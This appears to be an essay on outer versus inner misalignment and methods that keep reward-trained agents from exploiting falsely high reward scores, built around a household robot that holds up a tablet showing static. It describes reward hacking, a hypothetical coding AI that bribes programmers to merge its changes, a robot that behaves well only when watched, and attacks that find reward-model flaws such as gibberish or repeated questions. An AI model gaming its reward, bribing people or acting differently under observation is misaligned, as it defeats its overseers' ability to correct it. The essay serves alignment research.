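This ambiguity can also arise without a learned reward model. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes software, with programmers who merge its changes when they are good. The system's goal turns out to be getting people to click "merge", and it eventually steals money to bribe them. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization. The failure is inner if the design objective was useful software as judged by a programmer, but outer if the objective was the click itself, because bribery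 achieves that. In training, every click went to a useful change, so the feedback fits both objectives equally well.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo offers several ways to distinguish the two. The simplest is to look at competent but undesirable behavior in a new environment and ask how the original reward function would score it. A high score means outer misalignment and a low score means inner misalignment. Ngo warns that this distinction becomes unclear when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

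If a policy never encountered static in training, the reward model's score for static can't be a reason to classify the policy as outer or inner misaligned. The two robots trained with the original and the edited reward model have the same weights and do the same thing. Yet one would count as outer misaligned because its reward model gives static a 9, and the other as inner misaligned because its reward model gives static a −9.

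Ngo's refinement avoids this problem by classifying failures by cause. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards mainly caused it, and inner if the system's inductive biases (its built-in tendencies to generalize in some ways rather than others) mainly caused it. One rough measure is how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. Suppose a policy trained on ten million frames, 3,000 of which showed static and received a score of 9. Correcting that 0.03% of the scores would probably have prevented the habit, so the failure is clearly outer. For the policy that never encountered static in training, there are no such scores to correct.

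This version is the most useful one for the household robot, but it doesn't settle every case, because many failures have several causes. Suppose the raters did see 50 frames of static, and a careless rater gave high ratings to ten of them. The bad ratings and the network's tendency to reward speckle could both contribute to the score of 9. It isn't obvious how many bad ratings it would take to make this a failure of feedback rather than a failure of generalization.

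Whether the failure is outer also depends on what counts as good feedback. A robot that has learned to expose speckled surfaces will clean the carpet for the wrong reason. A rater who approves of the clean carpet has made no mistake if good feedback only has to reward the right actions, but if it also has to penalize bad reasons, the approval is wrong and the failure is outer. Ngo accepts a similar consequence of the causal definition, which is that more failures will count as outer if engineers learn to base rewards on a network's internal activity. Ngo considers this progress because such failures are easier to identify and fix.

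Another definition of misalignment depends on the system's goals, which it defines as internal representations of outcomes that strongly correlate with how highly the system values those outcomes. A planner that scores imagined frames has goals in this sense. A robot that only has a habit of lifting speckled objects may have none, in which case it would be neither aligned nor misaligned, even if it were useless for housework.

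Ngo also considers systems that keep learning after deployment. Suppose people notice the household robot with the tablet and give it low rewards. If it stops after a few corrections, better feedback would have prevented the problem, and Ngo calls it an online outer alignment failure. If the robot learns to avoid the tablet only when someone is watching, the feedback has not changed its goal, and the problem may be an inner alignment failure.

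Sources also disagree about how to classify reward tampering. Ngo puts it in its own category because neither outer nor inner misalignment seems quite right, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. The tablet is a borderline case of tampering because the robot tampers only with the reward model's input.

Because so many answers are defensible, "outer" and "inner" work better as names for two jobs than as categories of failure. The outer job is to give correct feedback in the situations that arise in training, and the inner job is to make sure the system also behaves well in situations the feedback didn't cover. For the household robot, the raters did the outer job well, but the designers didn't do the inner job when they trained the reward model. If they then used that model to train a policy, its mistake gave the policy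 incorrect feedback, which is a failure at the outer job.

### What the label changes in practice

A correct diagnosis tells the designers which training data to change.

| Case | Best label | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model on its own | Reward misgeneralization | The reward model's ratings |
| Planner that uses the reward model | Goal misgeneralization of the whole robot | The reward model's ratings |
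| Policy that met static in training | Reward misspecification, caused by reward misgeneralization | The reward model's ratings, then the policy's training |
| Policy that never met static | Goal misgeneralization of the policy | The policy's training, with correct scores for static |

More varied training can do harm if the reward model is wrong about the added inputs. For an agent like the one in CoinRun, the natural remedy is to add levels with randomly placed coins, which the game scored correctly. Suppose the designers try the same remedy on the policy that was never trained on static, and put a tablet in some of its training rooms. The household robot's reward model would give 9 to every frame of static, so the extra training would teach the robot to hold up the tablet more reliably. This would turn goal misgeneralization into reward hacking, so the designers need to correct the reward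 model before they add the tablets.

Extra data can backfire for the planner as well. If the designers train the simulator on many hours of recordings of a tablet showing static, the robot will predict static more accurately and choose it more often. The same recordings would help if people rated them and the designers trained the reward model on the ratings.

Two checks would help tell the cases apart. The designers can search the training records for static that received high scores. They can also correct the reward model, without retraining anything else, and see whether the robot puts the tablet down. A planner should put it down the next time it plans, while a policy that doesn't consult the reward model will carry on as before.

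The diagnosis also affects whether a more capable robot would be safer. Better perception and motor skills are the obvious fix for a robot that fails through incompetence, but they would help a robot that competently pursues static to find a tablet sooner and hold it steadier. A more capable reward model would help in that case, for instance one that recognizes static and has learned that seeing it is no evidence that the room is clean.

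Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent can only cause accidents. The anti-expert example supports this, since the competent agent did worse than a random one. The tablet example supports it less well, because a robot that stares at static for an hour leaves the room as messy as one stuck in a corner. The staring robot does more harm only if keeping the static in view requires something worse than neglecting the toys, such as taking the tablet away from a child or stopping its owners from switching it off.

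## Methods for keeping agents away from falsely high scores

A few ratings of random-pixel observations should be enough to correct the reward model's score for them. Finding the mistake is harder, and should preferably happen before the robot acts on it.

The most direct method is to keep rating what the agent does while it learns, which kept reward hacking temporary in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues. Even if the household robot's raters check only one random frame in a thousand, they have a 97% chance of seeing static when the robot spends an hour with the tablet. But they have only a 1% chance of seeing a mistake that lasts ten seconds, and if that mistake is knocking a lit candle onto the carpet, a later correction comes too late to prevent the damage.

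### Rating imagined behavior before the robot acts

People can also rate behavior that hasn't happened yet. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It first trains a network on recordings to simulate the environment. It then searches for simulated sequences of events that are worth asking about, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model trains on the labels, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent acts only after that, using the simulator and the reward model to plan.

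The search looks for four kinds of sequence:

- those with the highest predicted reward, which may include falsely high scores;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger;
- those on which several copies of the reward model disagree most;
- those least like anything the person has labeled so far.

In each case it maximizes J + λ log p, where J measures how well the sequence fits the description, p is the sequence's probability according to the simulator, and λ sets how realistic the sequence has to be.

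In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region in a square and avoid a trap. It started near the goal in training but near the trap in testing. When people rated only real behavior from training, the reward model never learned about the trap, and the agent failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap.

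The search also found falsely high scores. In the initial examples, the good states lay above and to the right of the neutral ones, so the reward model gave even higher scores to states farther up and right, past the goal. The reward model for the feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the person's head had the same kind of fault. Here, the first high-scoring queries were in the far corner. After the user labeled them neutral, later queries clustered inside the goal.

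The "user" in these experiments was a program that always gave the right label. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to find three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Rating the videos it generated took only another 10 hours. In the first round, the videos showed random actions. In the second, half showed what the reward model scored highest and half what it scored lowest.

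The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the remaining falls in training were due to the contractors' mistakes. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. An ordinary agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but fell more than 900 times while learning.

In another version of the arena, the reward signal depended on the distance between two blocks. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent, which had learned from people that the blocks were off limits, could do the task. This is encouraging for the tablet problem, since moving the blocks is also a way to get reward without doing the task.

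Contractors gave higher ratings the closer the agent was to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to an apple and never eat it. Rahtz and colleagues fixed this by adding a hand-written bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward dropped suddenly from at least 0.7 to at most 0.1. Such a drop normally means that an apple has disappeared, but an agent might also earn the bonus by turning away from an apple quickly enough.

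ReQueST would help the household robot only if the simulator can produce a picture of static, which is doubtful if it has seen only ordinary living rooms. If it can, a search for the highest-scoring frame would find static, and a person would mark it down. Requiring realistic sequences makes the search less likely to find static, because it steers the search away from strange frames. But when Reddy and colleagues optimized queries without this requirement in a car-racing game, the queries were incomprehensible, so they restricted the search to sequences that the simulator could produce. Rahtz and colleagues add that people have to be able to recognize an unsafe state when they see one, which they may not be able to do with subtle tampering by future systems.

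### Rating a simulator's mistaken frames

A planner's reward model also has to score frames that exist only because the simulator is wrong. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied this in a simple video game. A spaceship fires at three targets, and a hit earns 10 points, or 20 for a bullseye. The simulator predicted each pixel from a surrounding patch that was too small to show where the bullet had come from, so it drew garbled explosions that never occur in the real game.

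A reward function that follows the rules exactly gives 0 for a garbled explosion, because it rewards only real ones. The planner then predicts no reward for hitting targets and plays terribly, even though the reward function is correct on every frame the game can produce.

Talvitie ran the game and the simulator side by side with the same actions, and labeled each simulated frame with the reward from the real game at that moment. If the shot earned 20 in the real game, the simulator's garbled image of the explosion was also labeled 20. With a reward model trained on these labels, and a simulator trained in a similar way on its own predictions, the planner did about as well as it did with a perfect simulator.

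Talvitie also proved a bound that explains why this works. For a deterministic environment and actions chosen without looking at the state, the average error in a plan's predicted value is at most

the sum over steps t of γ^(t−1) × the average of |R(real frame) − R̂(simulated frame)|,

where R is the true reward, R̂ is the learned one, and γ discounts later steps. The simulated frames don't have to look right, as long as their rewards match.

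Suppose the household robot's simulator draws the tablet as a grey blur, which the reward model scores at 0. Someone standing in the room while the robot holds up the tablet can see that the room is still messy and rate it −2. Training the reward model on this pair lowers the blur's score to −2. But the robot has to hold up the tablet at least once under supervision, and the designers would have to repeat the exercise when a better simulator starts to draw static instead of a blur.

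### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach leaves the mistake in the reward model and discourages the agent from going where mistakes are likely. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, took the curiosity reward behind the noisy-TV problem and reversed its sign, so that an input loses points when a network fails to predict it. They calculate a penalized score,

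r_LCB = r − λ × (prediction error),

where r is the reward model's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. LCB stands for "lower confidence bound", a deliberately low estimate.

The prediction error comes from a second, smaller network trained to predict the numbers inside one layer of the reward model, given the same input. This network trains only on typical inputs, so its predictions for those are good and the penalty is small. Its predictions for unfamiliar inputs should be poor, making the penalty large.

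They tested this on a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, that wrote up to 512 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. The second network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the best accuracy at any number of answers per question, and the second is the accuracy with 512.

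| Test | Reward alone | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage on GSM8K. It also helped on the other two tests, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better. The BigBench-Hard results therefore mainly show that using the reward model there did more harm than good, and that a penalty can only partly make up for this.

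Some of the penalty's benefit may come from favoring the usual answer format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. But the answer also lacked the final line that the instructions required and that typical answers include. A penalty that favors the usual format would raise accuracy on such tests without detecting bad reasoning.

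Larger versions of the second network predicted the reward model's internal numbers about twice as accurately, but led to slightly lower accuracy with 512 candidates, 78% to 80% instead of 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that also predicts well on unfamiliar inputs no longer flags them. Changing what the network predicted had a larger effect. With 512 candidates and the same penalty weight, accuracy was 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's layer and 74.9% when it predicted the output of a random network.

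For the household robot, suppose the prediction error is 0.1 on ordinary frames and 6 on static, and λ is 2. A clean room then scores 3 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.8, and static scores 9 − 2 × 6 = −3. The robot therefore tidies, even though the reward model still gives static a 9.

This works only if the error for static is large, which isn't guaranteed. Kang and colleagues found that signals from unfamiliar images tend to fade inside a network, leaving an output close to a constant. If that happened in both networks and the two constants were similar, the error would be small. A planner searching for frames with a high penalized score could also find ones that fool both networks at once. Still, recognizing that a frame is strange should be easier than rating it. Xu and Denil's second network, for example, detected when the simulated arm's hand had left the picture.

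Yu and colleagues prefer their penalty to methods such as the KL penalty, which keep the whole distribution of an agent's behavior close to the original. They argue that those methods are too conservative because they treat every departure alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it. Their own penalty applies to individual answers, but it measures unfamiliarity rather than the reward model's error, so it can also penalize an answer that was scored accurately.

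### Using several reward models

Disagreement between reward models is another sign of an unfamiliar input. Designers train an ensemble, a set of models that differ only in their random seeds or training samples, and lower the score when the models disagree. The three rules for the speckled carpet make a small ensemble. All three give a clean room a 3, but they give static a 9, a 3 and a 6. The table shows what an hour with the tablet would earn under several ways of combining the three scores. Tidying earns 6,300 under all of them.

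| Combined score | Static | An hour with the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.0 | 20,640 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 3.6 | 12,116 |
| Lowest score | 3.0 | 10,200 |
| Average minus two standard deviations | 1.1 | 3,592 |

The robot picks the tablet in three of the four cases. Even using the lowest score fails, because no member of this ensemble rates static below a clean room. Adding a network that measures clutter by counting edges would fix this, since it gives static a very low score. An ensemble therefore protects the robot only if at least one member happens to have learned something that gives static a low score. If every member had learned the first carpet rule, they would all agree on 9, leaving no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members built on the same pretrained network are more likely to share such a mistake.

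Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how well disagreement between reward models predicts the quality of an answer. They trained two reward models to imitate a third, which served as the standard of quality. On ordinary answers from a language model, the gap between the two models' scores had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). On answers they had searched for to make the two models disagree, the correlation was −0.70. A very large disagreement is thus a useful warning, but penalizing small ones mostly adds noise.

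### Training on inputs found by search

Designers can also search for the reward model's mistakes and train on what they find. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking language model, rewarding it for answers that the target reward model scored above its average for ordinary answers but that a second reward model scored very low. The low second score is evidence that the answer really is bad.

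The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. Human judges agreed that the attacking model's answer was worse, even though the target scored it higher, in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, the Llama model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation.

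The researchers then used such answers to train smaller reward models. They paired about 1,000 of these answers with ordinary ones, labeled the ordinary answer in each pair as better without using human raters, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. When they used the new reward model to train a language model, the language model's quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. Its peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was less fragile training. The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

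Falsely high scores can remain even when an attack fails to find any. The attack looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses any mistake that both make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. The answers it finds also lack variety. Adding more than about 1,000 of them to the training data made the results worse, probably because the reward model overfit to this one kind of bad answer. A different search, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used in 2026 to find high-scoring gibberish, might succeed where this one fails. Nguyen and colleagues likewise kept finding new images that fooled their digit classifier after they retrained it.

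In the household robot's case, the designers' first search would find static, and they would train the reward model to score it low. The second search might find gravel or a knitted blanket held close to the lens, and the tenth might find patterns that don't resemble anything familiar. Each round makes the remaining mistakes harder for the designers to find, and probably harder for the robot too. A few rounds may be enough for a robot that finds high scores only by accident, but a planner that can search harder than its designers would need many more.

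### Treating the reward as evidence

The methods so far are meant to repair or discount the score. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead changes how the robot interprets it. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind, so the robot should treat that reward as evidence about what they want in those situations and as almost no evidence elsewhere.

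Their example is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The designer never thought of lava, and the reward she wrote doesn't mention it. Given that reward, the robot works backwards to the true rewards she might have had in mind. The probability that a designer with true reward w would have chosen this particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward that a robot following it would earn in the training environment),

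where β reflects how good she is at designing rewards. A high value of w for lava and a very low one lead to exactly the same behavior in a training environment without lava. The reward she wrote therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot's uncertainty about it stays as large as it was at the start.

The robot then draws a sample of possible true rewards and picks the route with the best worst-case score. Suppose a direct route takes 6 steps and crosses lava, a detour takes 10 steps and avoids it, and each step subtracts 1 from the score. If lava carries no penalty, the direct route is better, scoring −6 against −10 for the detour. If one of the sampled rewards gives lava a penalty of 100, the direct route's worst case is −106 while the detour's is still −10, so the robot takes the detour.

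In simulated tests, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each new map was lava. Robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when the designer had no lava detector and had fitted the reward to 1,000 sensor readings of 50 numbers each. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into known types, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

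Planning for the worst case also depends on each reward's arbitrary zero point. Suppose one possible reward gives action A 4 points and action B 1, while another gives A 0 and B 2. The worst cases are 0 for A and 1 for B, so the robot picks B. Adding 10 to both of the second reward's scores doesn't change which action that reward favors, but the worst cases become 4 for A and 1 for B, so the robot picks A. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble has the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by shifting each possible reward so that typical behavior in the training environment scored 0.

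By this reasoning, a household robot that knows its reward model was trained only on ordinary frames would not treat the 9 for static as evidence. It would consider a wide range of scores possible, plan for the lowest and leave the tablet alone. But the calculation needs a manageable set of possible true rewards, and these experiments used weighted sums of features. The researchers point out that no weighted sum of raw color values is likely to come close to what the designer wants, so for a robot with a camera, the idea is more a principle than a working method so far.

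### Asking a person to choose between rewards

A robot with several possible rewards can ask a person which one is right. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. The agent trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the far end, and then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two rewards that both fitted the training data, one high for reaching the right-hand end and the other high for getting the coin.

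A person looked at one high-scoring image for each reward and picked the one for the coin. The agent then trained on that reward in the new kind of level. The table shows how often different agents got the coin in 50,000 further levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two rewards, no human choice | 65.42% |
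| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

A single human choice corrected the agent's goal. In one level, the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the end wall, while the new agent went back for the coin. Even with the right goal, the new agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. It's hard to know how far the result extends, because Armstrong and colleagues tested only one game and the algorithm isn't public.

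For the household robot, the two rewards might be the first two carpet rules, one for speckle and one for the absence of clutter. They agree on every rated frame, but the speckle rule gives static a 9 and the clutter rule gives it a 3. If the robot has seen some unrated frames of static, it can detect this disagreement and ask a person to compare a frame of static with a picture of a clear floor. The person will easily choose correctly.

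Averaging the rewards without asking would not work for the robot. In CoinRun, an agent loses little by pursuing both rewards, since it can collect the coin and then run to the end. But the average of the two carpet rules gives static a 6, twice the score of a clean room, so the robot fetches the tablet. Asking also fails if the right reward isn't among the candidates, or if all the candidates agree on the score for static, since the robot then has nothing to ask about.

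### Agents that don't search for the highest score

In his 2022 essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner argues against any design in which an agent searches for the plan that a grader scores highest. Such an agent has a reason to find the grader's mistakes, and the better it searches, the more accurate the grader must be. Turner doubts that anyone will ever build a grader that can withstand this, so he recommends building a different kind of agent rather than trying to perfect the grader.

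He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, while another cares about doing whatever the mother would judge to be hard work. Only the second child benefits from fooling her. Similarly, a robot that cares about toys being in their box would gain nothing from static, even if a reward model gave the static a 9.

One reply is that the first kind of robot still needs some way to recognize a tidy room and compare plans. The network that does this will also make mistakes, and a thorough search for the most appealing plan could find them. A defender of Turner's view can answer that this robot, unlike one that wants a high score, has a reason to avoid plans that would merely fool it, because it wants the room to be tidy. This answer is convincing if the robot understands that its own judgment can fail, but the household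 robot in the example doesn't understand this.

A second difficulty is that nobody has a reliable way to give a robot the intended values. Turner's advice also removes only the danger that comes from planning. A robot trained with the flawed reward model can still learn the tablet habit by trial and error.

Designers who don't want to give up planning can at least limit the search. Suppose a policy trained on recordings of people tidying suggests plans, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If one suggestion in a million involves the tablet, such a plan will come up in about one search in 100,000 with ten suggestions per search, but in 63% of searches with a million. The "reward alone" figures in the table for Yu and colleagues' penalty show the benefit of stopping early, most clearly on BigBench-Hard. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find the best number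 of candidates. Limiting the search also loses good plans that the policy rarely suggests.

### When unfamiliar things are good

Penalizing unfamiliarity makes avoiding new things part of the robot's goal, even though designers add the penalty only because the reward model can't be trusted to score new things correctly. The tablet example doesn't show this drawback because nobody wants static.

Suppose the family puts up a Christmas tree. The reward model correctly scores the tidy room with the tree at 3, but the prediction error rises from 0.1 to 1.5. With a penalty weight of 2, the room scores 0 with the tree and 2.8 without it. A robot that maximizes the penalized score carries the tree to the garage. It fails to bring about good changes itself and undoes those that people make. A more powerful agent with the same penalty might try to stop the world from changing at all.

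Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept a version of this objection, noting that their cautious robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. The experiments in this area hardly test the problem, because a method can do well on them by rejecting everything new. The unfamiliar terrain in the lava maps was always bad, and in Yu and colleagues' tests, a correct answer could look like any other answer from the same language model.

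One way to protect the tree is to penalize the robot only for unfamiliarity that it causes. The penalty would then be λ times the increase in prediction error compared with doing nothing, with a minimum of zero. The tree adds no penalty because it is there anyway, and removing it doesn't raise the score. Holding up the tablet raises the error by 5.9, so static scores 9 − 11.8 = −2.8, and the robot still leaves the tablet alone. This method requires the robot to predict what would happen if it did nothing, and the robot would never put up a tree on its own initiative.

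If the robot can ask people for ratings, the penalty on unfamiliar inputs becomes temporary. The robot can send its owners a picture of the room with the tree, get a high rating, and train both networks on it, which makes the tree familiar. The owners would give the tablet a low rating, provided that the robot's question includes a view of the room.

The objection is therefore fairly weak for a household robot, which rarely loses much by waiting for an answer. It is much stronger for an agent whose job is to invent things, because its best results will be unlike anything in the training data, and a rater may need months to find out whether they are good.
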